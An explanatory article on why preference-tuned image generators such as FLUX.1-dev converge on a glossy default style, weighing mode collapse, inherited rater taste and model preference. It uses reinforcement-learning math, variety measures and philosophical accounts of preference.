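# Do Fine-Tuned Image Generators Have Aesthetic Preferences? The Evidence from Converging Styles

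## How image generators are tuned to human taste

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. They commonly follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training meant to make people like the pictures better. People score images or choose between two of them, and the training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the ones they prefer. Fine-tuned generators tend to have a recognizable default style, which appears when the prompt does not specify one, and their pictures tend to vary less than before.

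*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when FLUX.1-dev, a generator from the company Black Forest Labs, was tuned with several existing methods to score higher on HPS-v2.1, an image-rating program trained on people's choices. The test prompts included a "corgi pizza" in the Baroque style, a panda playing ping pong against an ostrich in the manner of Fauvism, and a hot air balloon in Pointillism, yet the tuned models produced pictures that resembled one another in style. The same happened when prompts asked for low-key lighting or black and white. Chen and colleagues trace the "overly smooth and glossy" finish to HPS-v2.1, which gave high marks to an oily, over-rendered picture that was supposed to be minimalist. A rating sheet in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion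 Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) lists the signs of this look as oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, abnormal highlights along the edges of objects, and textures that are too simple or too even. The glossy look is more than a default for prompts that name no style, since it also displaced styles that the prompts requested.

There are three ways to describe the tendency. Calling it a model preference means that the generator itself has something like a ranking of images that guides its output. Calling it an inherited rater preference means that the generator acquired the taste of the people whose judgments trained the scoring program, through training on that program's scores. Calling it mode collapse means that the training method has narrowed the generator's output to a few kinds of picture when many would fit the prompt.

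Both descriptions can apply at once, because a method that narrows output may narrow it towards what raters like, but one can also apply without the other. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a long training run in which the style changed quickly between stages, with a simplistic cartoon look across most prompts at two points. If the reward stays fixed during such a run, raters' taste alone cannot determine which style appears.

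### From noise to image

Most of the research on this question concerns diffusion models and flow models, two closely related families of generator. Both learn by undoing damage. During training, a program takes a real image and mixes it with random noise. For a flow model the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

where x_0 is the image, x_1 is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.3 the mixture is seven parts image to three parts noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns to estimate x_1 − x_0, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. A diffusion model uses a somewhat different recipe for the mixture and usually learns to predict the noise itself.

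Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the routine that operates the trained network, starts at t = 1 with pure noise. The network estimates the direction towards noise, the sampler takes a small step the opposite way, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network for the next estimate. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, worked with, takes 40 such steps in their default setting. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, show that both families reduce to one update rule, in which the new picture equals the old one plus the network's output times a step size. (For diffusion models the rule applies to a rescaled version of the picture.)

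An image generator can make different pictures from the same prompt because each picture starts from different random noise. Many diffusion samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step. An ordinary flow model doesn't, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the whole picture. When a generator loses variety, different starting noise leads to nearly the same picture.

### Denoising as a series of actions

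Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. To apply it to an image generator, researchers treat denoising as a series of actions, one per step. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the probability the generator assigns to each possible next picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scoring model rates the finished image. This formulation goes back to DDPO, a 2023 method, and newer methods still use it.

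The finished image gets a single score, which has to be used to train every step that produced it. Xue and colleagues give every step the same credit. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* that the earliest steps influence the final image less, so they reduce the credit by a constant factor for each step away from the finished image. They use a factor of 0.9 for aesthetic scores, so with 50 steps, the first step gets less than one per cent of the weight of the last.

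The methods now in wide use compare each image's score with the scores of other images generated for the same prompt. An image's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to images above the mean and lowers it for those below the mean. Four images with scores of 20, 22, 22 and 24 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Four images with scores of 22.0, 22.1, 22.1 and 22.2 have the same advantages. A difference that raters would hardly notice can therefore affect training as strongly, within its group, as an obvious one.

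Many of these methods also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the tuned model for moving away from the reference model, the generator before tuning. The penalty's strength, beta, sets how far the model can move for a given gain in score.

The group-based methods are recent. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, dates the rapid growth of work around Flow-GRPO to the middle of 2025, and counts applications in video, speech and 3D generation besides images. Three names recur in the evidence on default styles:

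- Flow-GRPO adds controlled randomness to each step of a flow model, so that the generator can explore, and then applies the group comparison, normally with a KL penalty. It uses 10 denoising steps in training and the full 40 afterwards.
- DanceGRPO applies the group comparison to diffusion and flow models alike, starts all images in a group from the same noise, and leaves out the KL penalty by default.
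- Diffusion-DPO does without a separate scoring model and trains on pairs of images that people have already compared, making the generator better at denoising the preferred image than the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

### Where taste enters

Human taste can influence an image generator well before any reinforcement learning. A developer who collects training images from the web can score them with an aesthetic predictor, such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image without considering its caption. If the developer discards every image below some threshold, ugly or plain pictures become rarer in the training data than they are on the web. A reference model trained on filtered images therefore already reflects somebody's taste, so a small difference between it and the tuned model does not show that taste had a small effect.

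Another way to tune a generator is supervised training on chosen images. People, or a program that stands in for them, pick a set of attractive pictures, and the generator continues its ordinary denoising training on that set. Its output moves towards whatever the pictures have in common, including traits that no one picked them for. If the curators liked sharp portraits and most of the sharp portraits happened to have blurred backgrounds, the generator also learns to blur backgrounds.

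Scoring models have drawn the most research. The people who train them are raters, and a rater either gives an image a mark or chooses between two images. PickScore, which Liu and colleagues used for Flow-GRPO, learned from a large set of choices between images made from the same prompt. A standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each image a score s and sets the probability that a rater prefers image A to image B at

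P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

When one picture scores 1 point higher than another, raters are expected to prefer it in about 73 per cent of comparisons. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of a glossy picture, the fitted gap is about 0.4. That is a modest majority, but training that only maximises the score does nothing to ensure that 40 per cent of the output suits the raters who preferred the other picture.

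Such datasets have grown. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry scoring model trained on about 5 million votes over images from more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. Its developers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. They also randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make the score less sensitive to them. They use separate rewards, rather than the human-preference score, to check whether a picture matches its prompt, and they penalize known ways of inflating the score.

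Scoring models that are meant to track human preferences can give conflicting results. When Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while its score from a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.417 to 5.888. A generator tuned on one scoring model learns that model's estimate of human taste, including its errors, from images that no rater ever saw. Over-optimization begins when the score keeps rising but people no longer like the images more.

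Some methods tune the generator to scores without trial and error. They require a differentiable scoring model, meaning that a program can compute how each small change to the image would alter the score, and they send that information straight back into the generator. These methods use the scoring model more efficiently than trial and error does. Kang and colleagues, who group them as direct backpropagation methods, find that they are also prone to over-optimization.

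Preference pairs can also train the generator directly, as in Diffusion-DPO. This avoids errors that a separate scoring model could introduce, but the training data still carries any bias from who the raters were and which pictures they were shown.

### Guidance: narrowing without raters

Not every loss of variety involves a rater. Most generators use a sampling setting called guidance, which strengthens the prompt's pull on the picture. In the usual form, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, treats the method as a blend of the two:

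guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Values above 1 move the picture further in the direction the prompt indicates. Kang and colleagues use 5.0 in their main experiments and 7.5 in another set.

A small calculation shows why guidance narrows the output. In theory, guidance weights each picture by the probability that the prompt describes it, raised to the power w. Suppose that a generator with no prompt produces close-up dogs and distant dogs equally often, and that "a dog" fits the close-ups with probability 0.9 and the distant ones with probability 0.3. At w = 1, close-ups make up 75 per cent of the pictures for that prompt. At w = 5, they make up 99.6 per cent. Real samplers only approximate this weighting, so the exact shares will differ, but in this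 example guidance makes a mixed output nearly uniform without using any human scores.

Strong guidance can also oversaturate colours, which is one feature of the glossy look. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sadat, Hilliges and Weber on removing this oversaturation. A fair comparison of a generator before and after tuning therefore has to keep the guidance scale the same, as Kang and colleagues did for all the methods in their main comparison.

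### Measuring variety

The most common measure of variety is the average distance between every pair of images in a set made from one prompt. Researchers use distances meant to reflect what people see rather than comparing raw pixels. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses region by region, which makes it sensitive to texture and local detail. DreamSim compares features of the whole image and is more sensitive to layout and subject. The choice of measure affects how large a difference in variety appears. Kang and colleagues tuned models by different methods to almost the same aesthetic score, 7.80 for a rival method and 7.87 for a version of their own. The mean DreamSim distance was 0.24 for the rival and 0.54 for theirs, more than double. The LPIPS figures were closer, at 0.36 and 0.51.

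An invented example shows how the average works. A generator makes four pictures, A to D, for the prompt "a teapot on a table". The table gives the distance between the two pictures in each of the six pairs, before tuning and after two rounds of tuning.

| Pair | Before tuning | After tuning, version 1 | After tuning, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A–C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
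| A–D | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| B–C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B–D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| C–D | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both versions halve the mean distance between the pictures. In version 1, all four teapots are closer together. In version 2, three are practically the same picture, and the fourth is about as far from them as it was at the start. This difference would matter a good deal to someone who wanted four usable alternatives, but it doesn't show up in the mean.

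An average of this kind also covers only one prompt at a time. Four teapots could differ in shape, angle and setting, and score well on distance, yet all have the same wet shine. If the generator put that shine on corgis and pandas too, it would have a pronounced default style that the per-prompt average might not reveal. Distance also doesn't measure whether the pictures still depict what they should. Kang and colleagues therefore track prompt alignment separately. They distinguish diversity collapse, where outputs become alike, from semantic collapse, where outputs stop matching the prompt, and illustrate both with a model whose pictures turn into abstract textures as its aesthetic score rises.

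Another approach is to measure coverage by requesting many styles and checking how many appear. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts for 27 art styles. For each generated image, they used features that encode style to find the most similar painting in a large reference collection. They then estimated what fraction of the collection the generator would reach with unlimited attempts. The score is that fraction divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings, so a generator that matched the real set would score 1. Untuned FLUX.1-dev scored 0.179. Tuning on HPS-v2.1 lowered the score to 0.130 with DanceGRPO and to 0.044 with Flow-GRPO, about a quarter of the untuned score.

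SRPO, the method of *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, was an exception in the same test. It raised style coverage to 0.234, so tuning towards human preference does not always reduce variety of style. But the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast across images, another of Chen and colleagues' measures, fell from 0.408 in the untuned model to 0.352 in the SRPO model. Chen and colleagues' own method came first on both measures, but they were promoting it and retrained the rivals themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution.

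They also asked 20 people which model best delivered the requested variety without repetition. For tone, the evaluators chose untuned FLUX.1-dev 26.7 per cent of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7 per cent. For style, the figures were 18.2 and 8.6 per cent. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows models tuned on PickScore also repeating similar subjects and arrangements of the scene, which a measure of style alone could miss.

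## What would count as a preference in an image generator

Measurements of variety can show that a generator's pictures have become more alike, and comparing the pictures with human scores can show whether they have moved toward what people rate highly. Neither shows whether the generator prefers that style. Economists and philosophers have several accounts of preference, most of them developed with people in mind, and whether a machine with a default style has a preference depends on which account one uses.

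A loaded die is a useful test case for these accounts. Suppose it lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. Few people would say that the die likes sixes. If it meets an account's criteria for preference, it means little that an image generator meets them too.

### Consistent choice

The simplest account defines preference by choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people choose instead of on their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a simple version of this "revealed preference" approach, in which X is at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The choices have to be consistent, so someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and leave X when offered another set containing both.

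For an image generator, the prompt can be treated as defining the available options. The prompt "a teapot" allows a glossy rendering, a matte photograph or a pencil sketch. Suppose that 100 pictures for this prompt include 70 glossy ones, 20 matte ones and 10 sketches. If the generator has a stable ranking, matte pictures should still outnumber sketches when the prompt excludes glossy ones.

The loaded die passes this test. When the sixes are ignored, the other faces come up in the same proportions as before. The same is true of any system that draws from one fixed set of probabilities and drops whatever the request excludes. Failing the test also proves little. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is no dessert, but takes it when the bowl also holds an orange. Her choices are inconsistent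 by the formal standard, although her tastes have not changed.

Choice also depends on what the chooser believes. Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), describes two men who go to the same pizzeria, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he thinks the one he prefers is closed. An image generator may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but its internal representation of the prompt plays a similar role. If a request for a minimalist poster produces something shiny and crowded, the generator may have failed to register "minimalist", or it may have registered the word and produced the gloss regardless. Only the second case is evidence of a preference for gloss. An experimenter could distinguish them by adding and removing the word while keeping the starting noise fixed. If adding the word makes the composition sparser but the surfaces stay shiny, the generator registered the word. Even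 then, many different preference rankings could explain the same behaviour.

### Comparative evaluation

The encyclopedia entry treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent (an individual or a group) ranks one thing above another in value. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that the preferences economists use are total, meaning they take everything into account. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), disputes this and argues that economists don't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants.

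A default style would be at most a partial preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people choosing between building designs, who may rank them one way for sustainability and another for looks before reaching an overall view. A leaning towards gloss would similarly be one influence among several, since a generator's pictures also depend on the subject, the layout and the wording of the prompt. It could still count as a preference, because philosophers often treat partial preferences as reasons for preferring one option to another.

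The requirement of evaluation is harder to meet. A generator can make glossy teapots more probable than matte ones without judging them better, since it may only have learned that glossy ones are common. The scoring model used in tuning does rate pictures, but the gap between two of its Bradley–Terry scores only predicts how often raters will choose one picture over the other. It can make that prediction without favouring either picture, just as a polling firm can predict an election without favouring either candidate.

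Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences only redescribe behavioural dispositions, and mentalism as the view that preferences are real phenomena. Some mentalists restrict preferences to humans and perhaps higher animals. They accept that machines, plants and institutions may behave as if guided by a ranking, but deny that these have the required mental states. On that view, an image generator has no preferences, whatever an experiment finds. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role, which for preferences is to evaluate alternatives and motivate action. They can leave the question open until someone finds out what the default style does inside the generator.

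### Patterns that help prediction

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that this is a permissive test, because any object qualifies as an intentional system if assuming that it will behave rationally gives useful predictions.

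In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real, and not just something an observer reads into the data, if some description of the data is more efficient than a complete list. He illustrates this with six frames of 900 dots each. A program drew five black bars in every frame and then added varying amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. With little noise, it is shorter to write "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white" and then list the exceptions. With enough noise, there are so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the complete list.

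A default style meets Dennett's standard for a real pattern. If 950 of 1,000 pictures are glossy, "glossy, except for these 50" is much shorter than listing the finish of every picture. But the die's throws contain a real pattern too, so saying that the generator wants something has to improve on a plain description of the pattern. "It likes gloss, so it makes most pictures glossy" is longer than "it makes most pictures glossy" and adds no predictions.

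In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes using the language of belief and desire only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This excludes thermostats, and it would exclude a generator that alters every picture in the same way, as a photo filter does. It might admit a generator that achieved the same end by different means. Suppose a tuned model deepens the contrast when asked for a charcoal drawing, but adds a soft glow behind the trees when asked for a foggy field, where strong contrast would look wrong. These changes have little in common visually, but "it does what makes the picture more appealing" would cover both and would predict what the model does with a new medium.

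Dennett also allows for two good descriptions of the same data. He imagines two people betting on the next item in a series, one using a simple pattern that produces many errors and the other using a complicated pattern that produces fewer. If both make money, both patterns are real. "Prefers gloss" and "samples from a narrowed range" could likewise both be true of one generator, but the first is justified only if it predicts something.

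### Agents, devices and degrees of goal-directedness

Two groups of computer scientists have turned this idea into calculations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system from its behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and mostly, though not always, takes the best action for reaching it. If the two descriptions start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

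P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that the possible agents assign to the observed behaviour and M_d is the same average for the possible devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent would be heading for one of the balloons. A device would react only to its last move and to whatever was in the square ahead. Some paths fitted the first description better and some the second.

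In an invented case, a generator with a default style makes four portraits, four landscapes and four still lifes, and all 12 are glossy. Under the agent description, the generator has one of two possible goals, gloss or matte, and an unknown error rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand. The probability of these results is then 1/13. Under the device description, each subject has its own unknown rate of gloss, again with every rate equally likely. The probability is then 1/5 for each subject's four images, or 1/125 for all 12. The formula therefore gives a 91 per cent probability that the generator is an agent.

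But a simpler device has one rate of gloss for every subject. It assigns the same pictures a probability of 1/13, and the result drops to 50 per cent. The first result was higher because it compared the agent with a needlessly complicated device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the observer's prior knowledge. They call the thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". A uniform default style is borderline for the same reason.

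They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for a purely reactive system. The network's moves differ greatly from one position to the next, though, and the goal of winning connects them.

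In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is. They begin with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success an agent could reach, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. The measure is how much better the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts what the system does than blind guessing would. The measure does not require the system to be good at reaching its goal.

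Suppose a picture can only be glossy or matte, and the utility function assigns 1 to gloss and 0 to matte. A generator that produces gloss 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53 bits per picture, and one that produces it 60 per cent of the time scores about 0.03. The loaded die scores about 0.42 bits per throw if the utility function rewards sixes. It is therefore easy to get a high score by looking at the output first and choosing a utility function to match. The measure would be more informative if the utility function were fixed in advance, for example as the scores of raters who had never seen the generator's pictures. There would then be no particular reason to expect a high score from a generator that had collapsed onto some arbitrary look.

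### Sampling without comparing

One objection is that a preference seems to require at least two options, and an image generator works on only one image at a time. When it produces a glossy teapot, it has no matte version to compare it with. Guidance comes closest to a comparison, but the sampler only combines the network's two predictions arithmetically, without rating either. On this objection, the generator is biased toward some results, as a loaded die is, but doesn't prefer them.

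Guala replies that preferences in economics are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A disposition links circumstances to behaviour, whatever the mechanism. In another of his examples, Tony has been ill after eating pepperoni pizza and later refuses it three times. The first time, his stomach turns. The second time, he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza. By the third, he refuses out of habit, without thinking. Guala counts all three refusals as expressions of the same preference. He extends the account to committees, crabs and robots, so the mechanism need not be psychological.

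A second reply appeals to how developers tune generators. Reinforcement learning treats denoising as a policy and adjusts it by comparing finished pictures. According to this reply, the comparison took place during tuning, and the generator retains its result, just as Tony's habit retains the effect of his illness.

Calling an image generator a "policy" doesn't show that it has preferences, since any rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy. The reference model was one before anyone tuned it, and so is the loaded die, with a single state and six actions. The scores, group means and advantages were all part of the training program. After training, a user can run a flow model with a deterministic sampler, which gives each step only one possible outcome instead of a range of next pictures with different probabilities. The formalism explains how the developers changed the network,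 but it does not establish that the network now contains a ranking.

The dispositional reply still holds against this rejoinder, but it requires behaviour to respond to trade-offs, and a default style may not. According to Guala, researchers can find an animal's preferences by changing what it has to give up. Laboratory mice that must work for different kinds of water systematically adjust how much they work. Hermit crabs given electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. Behaviour that was completely insensitive to trade-offs would fall outside the theory of choice, and Guala gives a cocaine habit as a rough example.

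A glossy style can conflict with other things the prompt specifies. An experimenter could increase that conflict by degrees, from "a teapot" to "a matte teapot" to "an unglazed clay teapot in flat grey light". If the generator had something like a preference for gloss, the gloss should persist where the conflict is slight and fade as it grows. Fading alone would not show a preference, since an untuned generator's pictures also lose their shine when the prompt describes something dull. It would be stronger evidence if a tuned model's pictures stayed shiny further into the series than its reference model's did, by a similar margin for teapots, horses and street scenes.

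The smooth finish of the tuned FLUX.1-dev models replaced styles named in the prompts. A look that appears regardless of the prompt may have stopped responding to what is given up to produce it. On Guala's account, that would weaken the case for calling it a preference, even though its persistence might seem to show an especially strong one.

### Where the preference would be

During tuning, a generator makes pictures and a scoring model ranks them. Developers normally release the generator without the scoring model. If having a preference means containing something that ranks, the released system may have lost its only part that did. The question is harder for Diffusion-DPO, which never uses a separate scoring model.

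The cause of the default style is easy to find. If the style appears after tuning and disappears when a developer restores the old weights, the change in the weights produces it. But this doesn't establish that the generator ranks images. To find a ranking, a researcher would look for something inside the generator that tracks how appealing the unfinished picture is and that changes the result when altered. A researcher could also recover a reward function by comparing the tuned model with its reference model, but that function may not be one that either model uses.

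Philosophers disagree about whether a preference requires an internal ranking. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett himself thinks a system can follow a rule that nothing inside it spells out. Birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them, because selection favoured wings that worked. Tuning is also a kind of selection, and it could produce a generator whose output follows a ranking that is written nowhere in its weights. On Dennett's view, the predictive tests would assess whether the output follows a ranking closely enough to count as a preference.

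The objection about sampling would not apply to some systems. Suppose that an online service makes eight pictures for every request, rates them with a scoring model and shows the customer the winner. The service ranks alternatives, and the ranking determines the result. But the preference would then belong to the service as a whole, much as a hiring preference can belong to a committee. Without the scoring model, the generator would still make pictures as before.

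### A taste acquired from others

If the generator has a disposition of the right kind, that disposition could be its own preference even though it came from training on other people's judgments. Otherwise, most people's tastes wouldn't be their own either. A woman who grew up among pale wooden furniture may like it all her life because her parents did, but the taste is still hers. It affects what she buys, and it would remain if her parents switched to chrome furniture. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that habituation partly determines people's preferences in food, which we still consider their own.

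A tuned generator resembles her in that its taste no longer depends on the current taste of the people it came from. If all the raters tired of gloss tomorrow, the generator would go on producing it until someone trained it again. Unlike the generator, she can reconsider. She may decide that pale wood is dull, or defend it against a friend who says so, and she enjoys living with it. Someone who thinks that owning a taste takes reflection or enjoyment has grounds for denying that a generator owns one, but those grounds would apply just as well to a generator whose style came from nobody.

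A generator can also inherit the scoring model's errors. If raters would have disliked the oily "minimalist" picture that HPS-v2.1 scored highly, a generator that learns to make similar pictures is not following the raters' taste.

A group of raters also does not always have a single taste to pass on. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates differently, so that majority votes put Smith above Jones, Jones above Brown, and Brown above Smith. Raters voting on three pictures could produce the same cycle. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each picture a single score. For these votes, it would score all three pictures the same, even though no rater thinks they are equally good.

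### How the descriptions fit together

Mode collapse, inherited rater preference and model preference concern different aspects of a default style, so evidence for one is often compatible with another. Mode collapse is about how narrow the output is, and inheritance is about where the style came from. Model preference is about whether the tendency works like a ranking within the system, so that some demands override it and others don't.

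One tuned generator might produce nearly the same cartoon teapot every time, even though its scoring model doesn't score cartoons higher than other styles. That would be collapse without inheritance. Another might produce glossy teapots 65 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent in its reference model, while varying the shapes, angles and settings as much as before. If raters like gloss, that would be inheritance with hardly any collapse. Neither pattern shows whether the generator has a preference.

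A simpler explanation, which needs neither raters nor tuning, is that a generator's default style may be the most common look in its initial training images. If most images with "fantasy castle" in their captions are shiny digital paintings, a generator that reproduces its training data faithfully will make shiny castles. This explanation works best for a style that the reference model already has, and does not by itself explain one that becomes stronger during tuning while the prompts and guidance scale stay the same.

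Untuned FLUX.1-dev already had far lower style coverage than real paintings, so most of the shortfall in the Flow-GRPO version predates that tuning. The earlier shortfall could have come from the original images, from guidance or from the company's earlier choices. The common-images explanation overlaps with the inheritance explanation if the developer filtered those images with an aesthetic predictor.

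The table shows what to expect when an experimenter changes one thing at a time, retraining from the same reference model where necessary and keeping the guidance scale fixed. A new scoring model is trained on the same raters' judgments, and a new training method uses the same reward. A model preference could come from any source, so most of its row contains no firm prediction, and the main test for it is changing the prompt.

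| Description | Change the raters | Change the scoring model | Change the training method | Change the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model preference | No firm prediction: a new source could give the model a new preference or none | No firm prediction, for the same reason | No firm prediction about the look; each tuned model needs its own test | The style persists where it costs little, gives way as the conflict grows, and may take different visual forms in different media |
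| Inherited rater preference | The style moves towards the new raters' taste | The style stays much the same; any difference points to scoring errors | The direction stays the same, though its strength may change | The style recedes where raters would have marked it down |
| Mode collapse | The look may change, but the output stays narrow | The look may change, but the output stays narrow | Variety changes markedly, for example with a stronger KL penalty | Different starting noise gives similar pictures for many kinds of prompt |
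| Common in the pretraining data | The style remains, since the reference model already had it | The style remains | The style remains unless training moves the model far from its reference | The style follows the images that usually accompany the words in the prompt |

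## What the training objective predicts

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known optimum, so we can calculate which pictures a perfectly trained generator would make. If those pictures vary little, a lack of variety in an actual generator may be a sign that training succeeded.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

Take a single prompt and suppose, for simplicity, that there is a finite list of possible pictures. Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model produces picture y, p(y) for the same probability in the tuned model, and r(y) for the picture's reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

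J(p) = average reward under p − beta · KL(p, p_ref)

KL(p, p_ref) is the average of log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) over pictures from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible p is called the tilted distribution:

p_tilt(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of p_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) over all pictures, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence between p and the tilted distribution gives

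KL(p, p_tilt) = KL(p, p_ref) − (average reward under p) / beta + log Z

Multiplying by beta and rearranging gives

J(p) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(p, p_tilt)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals the tilted distribution, so J is highest there. A network that cannot match the tilted distribution exactly maximizes J by making this divergence as small as it can. In effect, training fits the network to a target defined by the reward, the reference model and beta.

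Z cancels when the formula compares two pictures:

p_tilt(A) / p_tilt(B) = (p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. The reward gap is in an exponent, so small gaps in reward become very large gaps in probability. At a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 makes one output more than 10^43 times as likely as another that the reference model produced equally often. If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the beta, so a rare style remains just as rare relative to a common one that scores the same.

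As beta approaches zero, the picture with the highest reward gets all the probability, however small its lead. If several pictures tie, they split the probability in their reference proportions. Dymetman studies the case in which a checker gives each output a 1 or a 0. The limit is then the reference model restricted to the outputs that score 1. If the only test were whether a picture showed a teapot, perfect training would leave the mix of styles among teapot pictures unchanged.

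### A worked example with three styles

Suppose a reference model responds to "a teapot" with a natural photo 50 per cent of the time, a glossy rendering 30 per cent and a flat illustration 20 per cent. A scoring model gives the glossy renderings 0.6 and the others 0.5. Only differences in reward matter, so we can subtract 0.5 from each score. At a beta of 0.05, the weights are then 0.50 for photos, 0.30 · exp(2), or about 2.22, for glossy renderings, and 0.20 for illustrations. The weights add up to 2.92, so the glossy share is 76 per cent. The table gives the optimum for several values of beta.

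| Beta | Natural photo | Glossy rendering | Flat illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 48.5% | 32.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 41.9% | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.05 | 17.1% | 76.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 99.99% | 0.003% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would choose the glossy picture over the photo about 52.5 per cent of the time. That slight preference gives the glossy style three-quarters of the model's output at a beta of 0.05 and nearly all of it at 0.01. The raters' taste determines which style gains and beta determines by how much, so inherited rater preference and mode collapse both describe the result.

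Photos and illustrations have the same reward, so photos remain two and a half times as common as illustrations in every row. Glossy pictures overtake photos when beta falls below about 0.196, which is the reward gap divided by log(0.50 / 0.30). Above that value, photos remain the most common style, as in the reference model, even though their reward is lower.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability. These outputs do keep some probability at the optimum, but that offers little practical protection. At a beta of 0.01, a user would need to generate about 9,400 teapots, on average, to get one that wasn't glossy.

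The example gives every picture in a style the same reward. When rewards vary within a style, its weight is its reference share multiplied by the average of exp(r / beta), which depends heavily on the style's highest-scoring pictures. If the illustrations still average 0.5 but their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, then at a beta of 0.05 the spread alone multiplies their weight by exp(2), as much as the higher average does for the glossy pictures. The shares become about 53 per cent glossy, 35 per cent illustration and 12 per cent photo. A style can therefore grow because the scoring model gives a few examples of it very high scores, even if raters are unenthusiastic about the style in general.

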